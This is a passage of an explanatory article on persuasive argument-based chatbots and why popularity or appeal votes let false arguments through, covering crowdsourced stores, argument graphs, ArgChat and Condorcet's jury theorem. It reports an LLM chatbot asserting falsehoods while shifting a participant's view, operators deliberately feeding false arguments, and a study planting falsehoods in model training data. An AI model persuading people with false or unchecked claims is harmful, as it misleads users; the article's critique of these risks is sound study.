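# Persuasive AI chatbots that spread popular but false arguments, and how to guard against them

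## How argument-based chatbots work and how an argument can be popular and wrong

An argument-based chatbot tries to change a person's view or intention by giving arguments and answering the person's counterarguments. Its builders give it a conclusion to defend, while a customer-service chatbot mostly supplies information. In *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change*, Hunter (2016) listed areas where such programs might do good, including diet, exercise, smoking, vaccination, saving money, recycling, voting and safe driving. Researchers have since built several. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, a survey by Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues (2024), includes persuasive chatbots on COVID-19 vaccination, eating meat and cycling in the city, as well as two plainly political questions, nuclear energy and university fees in the United Kingdom.

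### One exchange

In 2021 the computer scientist Lisa Chalaguine and her colleagues tested a chatbot on people who were reluctant to get a COVID-19 vaccine. She later walked through one of its conversations in a PyCon DE talk, *Can ChatGPT convince you to get a COVID19 vaccine?* The user types that they are scared of side effects. A classifier, a small statistical model trained on short texts that people had written about the vaccine, assigns the message to one of a fixed set of worries. The program then looks up a reply filed under that worry and answers that a high temperature and flu-like symptoms are unpleasant, but much better than catching COVID. The user then says that nobody knows what will happen in the long term, and the program has a reply for that too. Next, the user mentions a friend's mother who had the vaccine and caught COVID anyway. No category fits, so the program gives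 a default argument, that if enough people get the vaccine to reach herd immunity, everyone can go back to travelling and meeting friends.

The first of these replies is a *counterargument*, an argument given in reply to another to rebut or outweigh it. This one concedes the side effects but outweighs them with something worse. Some counterarguments don't dispute any facts. *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who has no time for the gym because she looks after her children. A suitable reply, according to the paper, is that she could take the children swimming or roller-blading. The default argument about herd immunity is a weaker reply because it ignores what the user had just said and rests on a forecast that nobody could have confirmed at the time.

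### Stored replies and generated replies

The vaccine program is a *retrieval chatbot*, which picks its replies from a fixed store of written arguments. Researchers fill such a store by writing arguments themselves, by using software to extract them from documents, or by *crowdsourcing*, which means collecting arguments, or votes on them, from many paid or volunteer members of the public. Chalaguine's team crowdsourced the worries, because people's own reasons often differ in wording and substance from those in the literature, but drafted the replies with a colleague in digital health and had a healthcare professional check them. A *vetted argument* is a reply that a qualified person has written or checked before the chatbot may use it. All eight persuasive chatbots in the survey by Castagna and colleagues are mainly retrieval chatbots.

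A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes new replies by repeatedly calculating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It bases these calculations on patterns it learned from a large body of text. No particular person wrote the resulting argument, and it may not match any published sentence.

For safety, the difference is mostly in how much a reviewer can read before users do. The vaccine chatbot started with seven worries and two to four replies for each, about 21 arguments in all, and later grew to around 20 worries. A doctor can read all of that in one sitting. A chatbot about university fees, described below, drew on a collection of 1,288 arguments, which a reviewer could still read in full, though it would take much longer. An LLM has no such list. Its possible replies are practically unlimited, so a reviewer can only read samples or check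 each reply as it appears. Some designs mix the two approaches. Chalaguine suggested using tested, prewritten answers for common worries and ChatGPT for unusual ones, so a reviewer could read only the prewritten answers beforehand.

### A four-argument graph

Retrieval chatbots often keep their arguments in an *argument graph*, a network in which each point is an argument and each arrow shows which argument attacks which. Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, illustrate the idea with four arguments about university fees, here in shortened form:

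```
TAX                      STATE FUNDING              NECESSITY
Higher taxes would be    Paying for                 Universities need
unfair to people who --> universities is the    --> fees to keep
do not go to             government's job           running
university                                              ^


|
                         ACCESS                         |
                         High fees make university -----+
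                         inaccessible to students
                         from poorer families
```

Their working chatbot, which defended the fees, used a much larger graph of the same kind. The user types an argument in their own words. The program turns it into a list of numbers and looks for the stored argument with the closest numbers, using a measure called cosine similarity. It then replies with one of the arguments whose arrows point at that match. For example, a user who types that the state ought to pay would get something like the tax argument. If the program finds no match, it uses one of seven default arguments that members of the public had picked by vote. ArgChat, a current system, also matches arguments by cosine similarity, but uses a more modern language model to produce the numbers.

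Some systems also calculate which arguments "win". The standard method comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. A graph is a pair ⟨AR, C⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and C is the set of attacks between them. A set S defends an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some member of S attacks Y. In the simplest version, the system accepts every argument that has no attacker, rejects every argument those attack, and repeats this with what is left. Here Tax and Access have no attackers, so the system accepts both. It then rejects State Funding, which Tax attacks, and Necessity, which Access attacks, so the case for fees fails.

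Suppose someone adds a fifth argument, that no poor student has ever stayed away because of fees, with an arrow to Access. Nothing attacks the new argument, so Dung's method accepts it, rejects Access, and accepts Necessity. The new argument is almost certainly false, but this doesn't change the result because the calculation uses only the arrows. The method tests only whether a position survives the objections in the graph, so someone has to check whether the arguments are true before adding them.

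The same store of arguments can also support opposite conclusions. The chatbot in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) asked participants whether the UK should keep or abolish its £9,000 fee, then argued for the opposite side. Its builders made two graphs, of 106 and 119 arguments, from a pool of 146, so at least 79 arguments appear in both.

### Popularity, appeal, persuasive effect and accuracy

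A designer needs a way to choose between possible counterarguments, and four properties relevant to that choice are easy to confuse.

An argument's *popularity* is the number of people who give it. When Chalaguine's team asked people why they did not want the COVID-19 vaccine, the most common reasons were side effects, long-term effects and the speed of development. Some women also feared infertility, which Chalaguine described as fake news. A method that builds its graph from what people say will include both kinds of reason, and their popularity does not show which are false.

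*Appeal* is how much people like an argument or choose it when asked. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* that an appealing argument may not convince. People may like the idea of free education but still see that universities need money from somewhere. In their opposite example, a patient needs immediate treatment for a brain tumour. The argument for surgery has no appeal, but it will probably convince the patient, and the diagnosis behind it can be accurate.

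*Persuasive effect* is the change in belief, attitude or intention that a conversation causes. Researchers usually ask the same question before and after the conversation, but they also need a comparison group to estimate the effect properly. *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) reproduces part of a conversation about COVID-19 vaccination in which a chatbot said that shingles was the same as the common cold and that the typhoid vaccine came from "Streptococcus aureus", a bacterium that does not exist. After the conversation, the participant gave a higher rating on the study's measure of whether the other side has good reasons. One conversation proves little about whether the chatbot caused the change, but it shows that a participant's rating can rise even when the chatbot's claims are false.

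*Factual accuracy* is whether an argument's *checkable claims* (statements of fact that evidence could confirm or refute) agree with the best available evidence. Accuracy does not guarantee persuasion either. The mother with no time for the gym may accept that exercise is healthy and still not be persuaded to go. Some arguments contain no checkable claims. The argument that it is the government's job to fund universities, for example, is a view about what governments ought to do.

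A *popular false argument* is one that many people offer or endorse even though it relies on a false claim. Choosing arguments by popularity, appeal or persuasive effect would screen these out only if people reliably offered, liked or were persuaded by true arguments more than false ones.

### Ways of being wrong

A reference book is enough to expose the false claim in the typhoid example. Exaggerations take more care to check. The access argument is that high fees make university "inaccessible" to students from lower-income families. According to the Department for Education's *Widening participation in higher education*, 28.6% of English pupils who had been eligible for free school meals, a common marker of low income, were in higher education by age 19 in 2024/25. The rate for other pupils was 19.8 percentage points higher. So "inaccessible" is too strong, but the gap in participation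 is real. These figures don't show whether fees cause it, and the department attributes differences in participation largely to pupils' earlier attainment.

Other claims are true at first but later become false. England's maximum tuition fee was £9,250 from 2017 until it rose to £9,535 in 2025/26, according to BBC News' *University tuition fees rising to £9,535 in England*. For 2026/27, the Office for Students' *Access and participation plans* gives a standard maximum of £9,790. A stored argument quoting £9,250 would have been right for eight academic years but is now wrong. Outdated claims about trends are harder to spot, because nothing in their wording looks dated. Before 2022/23, a claim that the share of poorer pupils going to university had never fallen would have matched the official figures. The share fell that year for the first time since records began in 2005, as Cumiskey reported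 in *Proportion of poorer school pupils going on to university falls*, and it has kept falling since.

Someone can also mislead using only true statements, which is called *paltering*. On social media this may matter more than outright falsehood. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied vaccine posts on Facebook, including factual stories about rare deaths after vaccination. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that unflagged posts encouraging doubt about vaccines had 46 times the impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. The unflagged posts were less persuasive per view, according to MIT Sloan (2024), but far more people saw them. Because the figure reflects reach more than persuasiveness, it would not apply directly to a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot.

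Finally, the conclusion may not follow from the claims. Hunter gives the argument that there must be something in homeopathy because it has lasted so long. It has lasted a long time, but so have many ineffective treatments.

A fact-check in the narrow sense takes each checkable claim and compares it with evidence. It deals with these faults very unevenly:

| Fault | What a claim-by-claim fact-check can do |
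|---|---|
| False claim | Catch it, if good evidence exists |
| Exaggerated claim | Catch it, if the wording is definite enough to compare with figures |
| Outdated claim | Catch it only if someone repeats the check |
| True claims that mislead | Usually miss it, since every claim passes |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Miss it, unless the checker also judges the reasoning |

Software does not yet close the gap in the lower rows. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a test on news previews, standard AI models often failed to detect misleading omissions. Models that reason step by step detected more of them but also flagged many harmless previews. In *RCMN* (2026), models given a claim and brief context could often predict how readers were likely to take a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when it did so by leaving something out. True statements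 can also mislead the models themselves. When *MisleadQA* (2026) added a true but inapplicable statement to questions that models had answered correctly unaided, the models switched to the wrong answer on 29% of them.

### Accident and intent

Most of the faults above can get into a chatbot unintentionally. In a retrieval chatbot, this usually happens because nobody checked the arguments, as the researchers who built the 2019 chatbot on eating meat acknowledged about their crowdsourced counterarguments. An LLM may learn falsehoods from its training text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on documents containing planted falsehoods. When asked directly, the models chose the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. Training on truthful corrections restored the right answers but not the decisions that depended on them. In a second test, which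 used false posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, correction removed the posts' inflated number of arrests, but models still repeated the misleading story that police had arrested people for arson.

In deliberate use, the operator, the person or organisation running the chatbot, wants people to believe the falsehood. Hunter noted early on that persuasion has no built-in rules, so arguments can be inconsistent, irrational or untrue "if they persuade", though he added that such arguments may backfire with some audiences and raise moral and regulatory problems. An operator can put false arguments into the chatbot's store of arguments or instruct an LLM to write them.

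A third case lies between carelessness and deliberate deception, and is probably easier to fall into than either. An operator who doesn't want to deceive anyone picks the arguments that score best on appeal or persuasive effect and never checks their accuracy. False arguments then stay in use as long as they score well. Checking arguments before use would help this operator and the careless one, but it does little about an operator who wants people to believe a falsehood, unless someone else does the checking.

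## The crowdsourced chatbots in which the problem was first described

Lisa Chalaguine, Fiona Hamilton, Anthony Hunter and Henry Potts of University College London (UCL) developed the 2019 chatbot on eating meat while looking for a cheap way to supply a persuasive program with arguments. Their paper includes both the rule to use only the highest-ranked counterarguments and a warning that popular arguments can be wrong.

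The researchers asked the public because no central list of counterarguments to eating meat existed, and because an argument that convinces a professional may not convince the average meat eater. Crowdsourcing was also fast and kept the researchers' own preferences out of the collection. Chalaguine and colleagues pointed out that the method "does not require professional research", which makes it cheap but also removes the person most likely to notice a false claim.

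### From 111 reasons to a ranked list

The team recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. First, 40 meat eaters gave their main reasons for eating meat, 111 in all, averaging seven words each. A program that clusters texts by similarity sorted 81 of these into seven groups. The researchers merged two groups about taste, which left six popular reasons: taste (40 arguments), nutrition and protein (15), health (11), being filling (6), being quick and easy to cook (6) and variety (3).

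They discarded the other 30 arguments. Some were unique, but others made the same point in words too different for the program to match. For example, one person had been "brought up eating meat" and another's parents always served it. So an argument's measured popularity depended partly on how similarly people phrased it.

The team then collected counterarguments. Ten meat eaters and 10 vegetarians each wrote one reply to each of the six reasons, giving 20 replies per reason. Another vote followed, in which 20 meat eaters and 20 vegetarians could choose as many replies as they liked. Meat eaters chose an average of 7.55 of the 20 and vegetarians 9.7. Both groups chose slightly more of the replies written by meat eaters, but vegetarians wrote the top-ranked reply to all six reasons. The team therefore collected the rest of its material only from vegetarians. Ten of them each wrote a suggestion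 for eating less meat and four arguments about consequences, two about the eater personally and two about the wider world, with one positive and one negative in each pair.

After another vote, the researchers kept the three arguments of each kind that meat eaters had ranked highest, along with the top three replies to each of the six reasons. The shorter version that Chalaguine and colleagues published at a conference gives the same rule for keeping arguments but describes a simpler procedure, in which only vegetarians wrote counterarguments and only meat eaters voted.

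The voting instructions matter more than who voted. The researchers asked voters to select the counterarguments that were best at communicating their message. They wanted clear, understandable examples of each kind of argument, and wrote that they were not interested in whether the message was believable or convincing. A voter could therefore follow the instructions and still vote for a claim they thought was false but well put. In the longer version, Chalaguine and colleagues add that they did not determine whether the arguments were true and that some might be factually incorrect. The conference version omits this note.

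The vote was also small. Suppose 38% of all meat eaters would choose a given reply, which was about the average rate. A sample of 20 would then give it seven or eight votes on average, but chance would typically move the count by about two in either direction. Luck could easily decide which argument came third and entered the chatbot's store, and which came fourth and was left out.

### What the selection favoured

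Before building the chatbot, the team showed the top three arguments of each kind to another 100 meat eaters and asked which ones appealed to them. Arguments about consequences did best, with participants choosing between 47% and 55% of them. They chose 33% of the suggestions and only 6% of the direct counterarguments, which negate the user's own reason. Meat eaters had chosen 38% of the direct counterarguments in the earlier vote, but they had answered a different question and seen one kind of argument at a time rather than all the kinds together. An argument's rank can therefore depend heavily on how the researchers run the vote.

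The team then dropped the two less popular kinds and gave the chatbot only arguments about consequences. These nearly always contain a checkable claim, because they predict what meat will do to the eater's body or to the environment, whereas a suggestion such as having one meat-free day a week contains almost nothing that could be false. Choosing the most appealing kinds therefore had the side effect, which the paper does not discuss, that the chatbot made more factual claims, none of which the researchers had checked.

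The paper includes one example of each kind. The researchers also showed these to the contributors as a guide, so the examples show what the contributors were trying to write, though the chatbot did not necessarily use them.

One example argument is that eating less meat "will decrease your cholesterol level" and so reduce the risk of stroke and heart disease. This is partly right, since many meats are high in saturated fat, which raises LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to heart disease. But "will" is too strong, because the result depends on which meat a person gives up and what they eat instead. Someone who replaces fatty beef with beans will usually lower their LDL cholesterol, while someone who replaces chicken breast with cheese may not. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give a more careful argument, that some meats are high in saturated fat and that eating a lot of it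 can raise cholesterol. Voters choosing the reply that best communicates its message would have no reason to prefer the careful wording.

Another exaggerated argument is that cattle need so much land that forests "have to be cut down". Clearing land for pasture does cause much of the world's tropical deforestation. The argument is less accurate about beef from cattle that graze on long-established grassland, although imported feed can still link that beef to cleared forest.

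The example of a direct counterargument has a different problem. In it, the reply to "I eat meat because it tastes good" is that raw, unseasoned meat does not taste good. Accepting this gives a reader no reason to eat less meat, since few people eat it raw and unseasoned.

None of these examples is an outright falsehood, and the researchers did not report finding one among the arguments their chatbot used. They described the spread of false arguments as a risk.

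### The trial

The chatbot ran on Facebook Messenger and did not interpret what people typed. Each participant first said whether they would consider eating less meat, on a five-point scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". They then chose whether they cared more about their health or about the environment and animals, and picked their main reason for eating meat. The chatbot presented 12 counterarguments one at a time, and the participant answered "agree" or "disagree" to each. At the end, the participant used the same scale again. The researchers counted each step up as one *intention point* and each step down as minus one.

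One version of the chatbot gave only arguments that addressed the participant's stated concern. The other ignored the concern and gave three arguments of each of the four kinds, so about half of its arguments were relevant to the concern anyway. The team also tried two ways of responding when a participant agreed. In the plain variant, the chatbot moved on to its next argument. In the questioning variant, it asked "Why do you eat meat then?", which irritated many people. This made four groups, with 50 people in each:

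| Chatbot | Total intention points | People who moved up | People who moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, addressed the concern | 32 | 28 | 0 |
| Plain, ignored the concern | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Questioning, addressed the concern | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Questioning, ignored the concern | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Addressing the concern seems to have helped in both variants, although the numbers are small. Among people who chose the environment in the plain variant, 11 moved up with one version and 7 with the other, a difference that could be chance. Every group talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell how many people would have moved up without a conversation. The trial also measured only stated intentions, immediately after the chat. Nobody recorded what the participants went on to eat, and someone who moved from "might" to "probably would" may not have changed their diet.

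In the plain variant, participants disagreed with about 3.5 of the 12 arguments on average, whichever version they used. In the questioning variant, they disagreed with about four. People accepted arguments outside their main concern about as readily as the others, but were less likely to change their intention after hearing them. The number of "agree" answers would therefore have been a poor measure of which version was more persuasive. It also would not have shown whether the arguments were accurate, since people can agree with a false claim that they have no way of checking.

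The "disagree" answers might have been more useful. When someone disagreed, the chatbot asked why, stored the answer as a new argument, and went on to its next point. A participant who recognised a false claim could have explained what was wrong with it, but the chatbot would still have used the same claim with the next person. A team could have found some of the chatbot's mistakes with little effort by reading these answers for corrections.

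### The rule and its caveat

In their discussion, Chalaguine and colleagues write that restricting the chatbot to the top-ranked replies "assures that no inappropriate arguments are chosen". They immediately warn that this approach could spread invalid arguments that "despite being popular, might contain wrong information". They list factually inaccurate arguments among the risks they want to explore in future. Both versions of the paper contain the restriction and the warning.

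The two statements are compatible if "inappropriate" does not cover every false argument but means something narrower, such as off-topic, confusing or unsuitable as a reply. The paper does not define the word, but the team's earlier work supports this reading. In their 2018 study of women's reasons for not exercising, Chalaguine and colleagues counted an argument as "meaningful" if enough people from the same group as its author considered it appropriate. This tests whether an argument makes sense to its audience, so a clear and relevant falsehood could get many votes, although an irrelevant or unreadable reply would probably get few.

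In the 2018 study, the researchers also deleted 10 conversations by hand because women had mentioned conditions, such as depression, social anxiety or scoliosis, that called for professional advice. Someone therefore read the conversations closely enough to notice sensitive subjects, and could have looked for doubtful claims at the same time, though they probably wouldn't have known enough to settle them all.

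The 2019 study did not test the rule, even in its narrower sense. A test would have needed a qualified person to read all the counterarguments, mark which were inappropriate and which were false, and compare the top three in each category with the rest. Without that comparison, "assures" is too strong a word for the rule's effect on inappropriate arguments, and there is no evidence that the rule keeps out false ones. There are also reasons to expect votes to be a poor guide to truth.

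The trial does not seem to have followed the rule strictly either. Keeping the top three arguments of each kind gives six for each concern, three positive and three negative, but the chatbot version that addressed the participant's concern used 12, six of each. Neither version of the paper explains where the extra arguments came from. If they came from the same lists of ten, the selection was not very strict, because the chatbot used more than half of what the vegetarians had written in those categories.

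### The university-fees chatbot

The meat chatbot could only work through its list. In 2020 Chalaguine and Hunter built a chatbot that responded to what people typed, which required a much larger store of arguments. The public supplied its 1,288 arguments about university fees, which formed a graph five levels deep with an average of three counterarguments per argument. The chatbot looked for the stored argument most similar to the user's and replied with a counterargument to it.

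Castagna and colleagues describe crowdsourcing of this kind as a way to acquire "(high-quality)" arguments. Chalaguine and Hunter presented a simple filter that let an argument into the graph only if it contained at least one *topic word*, a common word that they considered meaningful in a discussion of fees, such as "loan", "tax" or "career". This removes some irrelevant answers but does not check accuracy, so a false claim about student loans passes as easily as a true one.

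The researchers used voting only for the seven default arguments. They chose the top-ranked ones and described voting as a way to select the best. The graph itself relied on the topic words.

The researchers also sorted the topic words into five concerns: student finance, government finance, employment, free education and fairness. They then trained a classifier to predict which concern a user's message raised. One version of the chatbot replied with a counterargument that addressed the same concern, or with a default argument if it found none. The baseline version picked a counterargument at random.

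This could favour a false argument. Suppose two contributors had answered the argument that high fees keep out students from poorer families. One wrote, correctly, that eligible students in England can get a loan for the full fee and pay nothing upfront. The other made the false claim from the earlier fees example, that no student from a poor background has ever stayed away because of fees. Both answers contain a topic word, so both enter the graph. The program files the first under student finance, because of "loan", and the second under fairness, because of "background". A user then types that university should be affordable for everyone, whatever their background. The classifier will probably label this as fairness, so the chatbot gives the false reply instead of the accurate one. The baseline version would give each reply about half the time. The chatbot will match similar objections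 from other users to the same stored argument, and may give them the same false reply.

In the trial, 50 people used each version. After the conversation, 23 of those who used the concern-matching version had moved towards keeping the fees, and one had moved away. With the baseline version, four had moved towards keeping the fees and five had moved away. As in 2019, the groups were small, and the researchers asked for opinions straight after the chat. Still, the difference is large for two programs that drew on the same arguments, and it suggests that a relevant reply is much more persuasive than a random one. Nothing in the method limits that benefit to true replies. The researchers also asked participants whether they felt understood, whether the arguments were relevant and whether the chatbot had addressed all their points, but not whether anything it said seemed wrong.

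The default arguments reached far more people than the rest. In an average conversation the chatbot gave 12 arguments, seven defaults and five from the graph. There were only seven defaults, so a typical user must have seen nearly all of them unless the program repeated itself. Over 50 conversations, each default would have been used about 50 times. The graph would have supplied about 250 replies, or roughly one for every five arguments it held. The real figures would be less even, since some objections come up far more often than others. But a false default would have reached almost everyone, while most false arguments in the graph would have reached nobody in a trial of this size. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the seven defaults, then read the replies to the most common objections.

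A store like this at least stays the same between conversations unless its builders change it, so it is worth checking once. The UCL group did this with the much smaller store of its 2021 vaccine chatbot.

### ArgChat

ArgChat runs on a University of Perugia website, and its store of arguments grows as people use it. *A Chatbot Extended with Argumentation* (Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi, 2021) describes a similar, earlier chatbot that argued for or against a topic and calculated which argument to offer. Both systems use a graph to record which arguments support or attack each other.

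According to the user guide for ArgChat, a person chooses an argument that has already appeared in the conversation, says whether they want to attack or support it, and types their own argument. The program compares the new message with the stored ones. If it finds a close match, it treats the message as the same argument and may save the new sentence as an alternative wording. If it finds no match, it takes these steps:

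1. It gives the message a new identifier and finds the stored arguments most closely related to it.
2. A small LLM, Qwen3 8B, proposes which of these the new argument attacks or supports, and which attack or support it.
3. The program discards proposals that are invalid or badly formed, and separately adds the attack or support that the user declared.
4. It saves the new argument in the shared store for that topic, where it becomes available in later conversations, including those with other users.

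All the checks in the guide concern the structure of the graph. For example, the program checks that the user is replying to an argument that has already appeared, that the declared relation does not contradict one in the store, and that each proposed relation has a valid type. The guide acknowledges that these checks cannot guarantee that the proposed attacks and supports are correct, and that the store may need human inspection. It describes no step in which a person or program compares a new claim with evidence. The ArgChat download page still lists the source code as "coming soon", so outsiders cannot yet inspect it for checks that the guide omits.

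A false argument can therefore enter ArgChat if a single user types it once, even if it is unpopular. The program does not use votes to choose its replies either. It looks for arguments that fit its dialogue rules and uses the first valid answer that its reasoning software returns, without ranking them by relevance or persuasive effect. This means a falsehood gains no advantage from being popular, but the program also lacks whatever protection votes might have given against nonsense.

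The rules can also favour a falsehood just because it is new. Suppose a user attacks a true argument with a made-up claim, and nothing in the store attacks that claim, directly or indirectly. The calculation then accepts the claim and rejects the true argument, as Dung's method does in the fees example earlier. In CON mode, the program adds the claim to the graph and does not reply. In PRO mode, it looks for an argument that supports the claim or gives another reason against the true argument. If the LLM finds a stored argument that attacks the claim, the program can answer with that instead, but the store is least likely to contain one when the falsehood is new and unusual.

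Later, another user may make the true argument. Because the chatbot has stored the made-up claim as an attack on that argument, it can reply with the claim. The second user may not know that the claim came from an earlier user.

The problem is harder to notice when a new argument closely matches an existing one. The guide warns that the program may occasionally merge related arguments that express different positions, so an exaggerated sentence could become an alternative wording of an accurate argument. Users who expand the message can see all of its wordings, so a reviewer who had approved the original argument would also have to read each new sentence.

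ArgChat makes such a review fairly easy. Its Topics page shows the whole graph for each topic and lets visitors separate the original arguments from those that users added. The guide advises researchers to use a fixed copy of a topic for experiments that others need to reproduce, because conversations at different times may draw on different sets of arguments. A fixed copy would also help with accuracy, since an operator could let the public talk only to a reviewed copy and hold back each new argument until a person had read it. Users would lose little, because the program could still respond to a new argument within the conversation where it first appeared.

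## Whether the highest-ranked arguments are the true ones

Using only the highest-ranked counterarguments would keep false ones out of a chatbot if people reliably voted for what is true. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is a good guide to the truth. His theorem helps explain why crowds are sometimes very accurate, and why a popular falsehood can easily win a vote.

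### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, such as whether a claim is true. It rests on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. Every voter has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is more than one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one was right doesn't change the probability that another was. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that probability approaches 1.

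For an odd number of voters, n, that probability is:

```
P(majority is right) = sum of  C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)
                       for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n
```

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The formula adds the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, because any one of the three could be the person who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly better than the 0.6 for one voter.

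| Number of voters | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, each voter's chance of being right, p, is below one half, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In a panel of 21, about the size of the group of meat eaters who ranked counterarguments in 2019, the majority will usually be right if each member has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly, but wrong about five times in six if each has a 40% chance. More voters would have made the 2019 ranking less dependent on luck, but more accurate only if the typical voter was right more often than wrong.

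### Shared misconceptions

People's mistakes are not spread evenly, so the first column of results may not be the normal case, even though people are often right more than half the time across a wide range of questions. Voters who have never met may have read the same misleading headline or heard the same myth at school. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other but doesn't remove these shared influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such common causes make votes correlate, which breaks Condorcet's independence assumption.

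Suppose a panel of 21 people votes on a list of claims. Each person has a 70% chance of being right on four-fifths of the claims, but only a 30% chance on the remaining fifth, which involve familiar myths. The panel will get about 97% of the ordinary claims right and about 97% of the myths wrong, for an overall accuracy of 78%. A panel of a million would reach only 80%, because it would still get every myth wrong. Applying Condorcet's formula to the average voter's accuracy of 62% would wrongly suggest that a large enough panel is almost infallible.

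The popular false arguments that a chatbot might spread are likely to come from the fifth of claims on which the panel does badly. A crowd could therefore judge claims well in general and still approve most of the popular falsehoods that the rule is meant to catch.

### Voting on a different question

Voters in Condorcet's jury theorem are trying to find the right answer, but Chalaguine and colleagues asked participants only which arguments were well put. Even a panel of nutrition scientists could therefore have ranked a false argument first.

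The question voters are asked can matter a lot. In an invented example, ten vegetarians and ten meat eaters see five reasons to eat less meat, and each person can vote for as many as they like. They vote once for the arguments that make their point well and again for the ones that are accurate.

| Argument | True? | Votes for "well put" | Votes for "accurate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat sits in your gut for years. | No | 15 | 8 |
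| If you give up meat, you will never have a heart attack. | No | 13 | 5 |
| Eating a lot of processed meat raises your risk of bowel cancer. | Yes | 11 | 14 |
| Beans, lentils and tofu are good sources of protein. | Yes | 9 | 17 |
| Beef usually causes more greenhouse gas emissions than beans with the same amount of protein. | Yes | 6 | 12 |

A chatbot that used the top three arguments would have two false ones and one true one on the first question, and three true ones on the second. The voters and their knowledge are the same in both cases.

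Changing the question still leaves the problem of shared misconceptions. If 13 of the 20 voters had believed the claim about meat in the gut, it would have ranked third for accuracy and displaced the argument about beef.

### What people rate when they rate arguments

Researchers have collected much larger sets of votes on arguments, mainly to train software to recognise good ones. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, collected judgements on 16,927 pairs of arguments from two debate websites. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of the same question. Five paid workers judged each pair, saying which argument was more convincing or that the two were equal, and giving a reason. About 3,900 people took part. Their instructions included "do not judge the truth of the proposition". "Proposition" may have meant the position under debate more than each supporting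 fact, but the workers were not asked to check facts either.

In one pair, both arguments favoured compulsory physical education. The first claimed that 112,000 people had died so far that year for lack of physical activity. The second was a complaint about the children of rich parents. The five workers who compared them did not have to check whether the figure was correct. Four preferred the first argument, and one of them explained that it "uses statistics". The fifth called it a draw because neither argument cited any evidence.

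Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of the workers' explanations and found that people often mentioned facts, examples or an outside source. So people seem to reward signs of accuracy, which should help true arguments as long as writers are honest. But a reader who doesn't check an invented statistic can give it the same credit as a real one.

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected 6,257 arguments and had 15 to 17 people judge each one. The raters had to put aside their own opinion and say whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument, exactly as written, in a speech. For a separate set of 14,000 pairs of arguments, the raters said which one most people would prefer, which is close to predicting popularity.

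In one of these pairs, about banning the sale of violent video games to minors, every rater preferred the argument that children copy the media they consume and will become more violent without a ban. This was a sensible choice because the rival argument was badly garbled. But researchers still disagree about whether violent games make children violent, and the raters' vote doesn't help to settle that.

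IBM's larger collection has 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, and ten people rated each argument. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) again asked raters whether they would recommend each argument for a speech. They also offered extra pay for arguments that scored well, which gave contributors a reason to write what raters would like.

The raters agreed only slightly on the quality of arguments. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they averaged 0.12 on quality, compared with 0.83 on which side an argument supported. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten votes into two sets of five, the two sets' scores had a correlation of only 0.42. Results were more consistent when people compared pairs of arguments. Toledo and colleagues had people judge 500 pairs again a few months later,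 and the two rounds had a correlation of 0.81. Comparing pairs is therefore a better way to measure preference, but raters who share a misconception can be consistently wrong.

None of these projects checked the arguments' claims against evidence. In the field's most widely used rating scheme, the quality closest to accuracy is the *acceptability* of an argument's premises, which *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) lists as one part of logical quality. When three experts at IBM rated 100 arguments on ten qualities from this scheme, the best- and worst-scoring arguments differed most in relevance to the issue and persuasiveness. Other projects have had people rate reasonableness, organisation and appropriateness (*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, 2025), but raters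 can judge all of these qualities without looking anything up.

So we can't tell from these studies how often convincing arguments are false. A builder who took the top-rated arguments from one of these collections would probably get clear and relevant ones, but would still have to check them. The same is true of arguments ranked by software trained on the ratings. Gretz and colleagues trained a language model whose predictions correlated at about 0.5 with people's scores, which would let a builder rank new arguments without asking people to rate them. Researchers still use the collections to measure persuasion, for example in *Persuasion Index* (2026).

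### Asking people about accuracy

Crowds do much better when researchers ask them about accuracy. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out, largely because they were spreading widely or seemed likely to be misleading. They recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each person the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles. Half also saw the publishers' names. Everyone rated each article on seven questions related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score.

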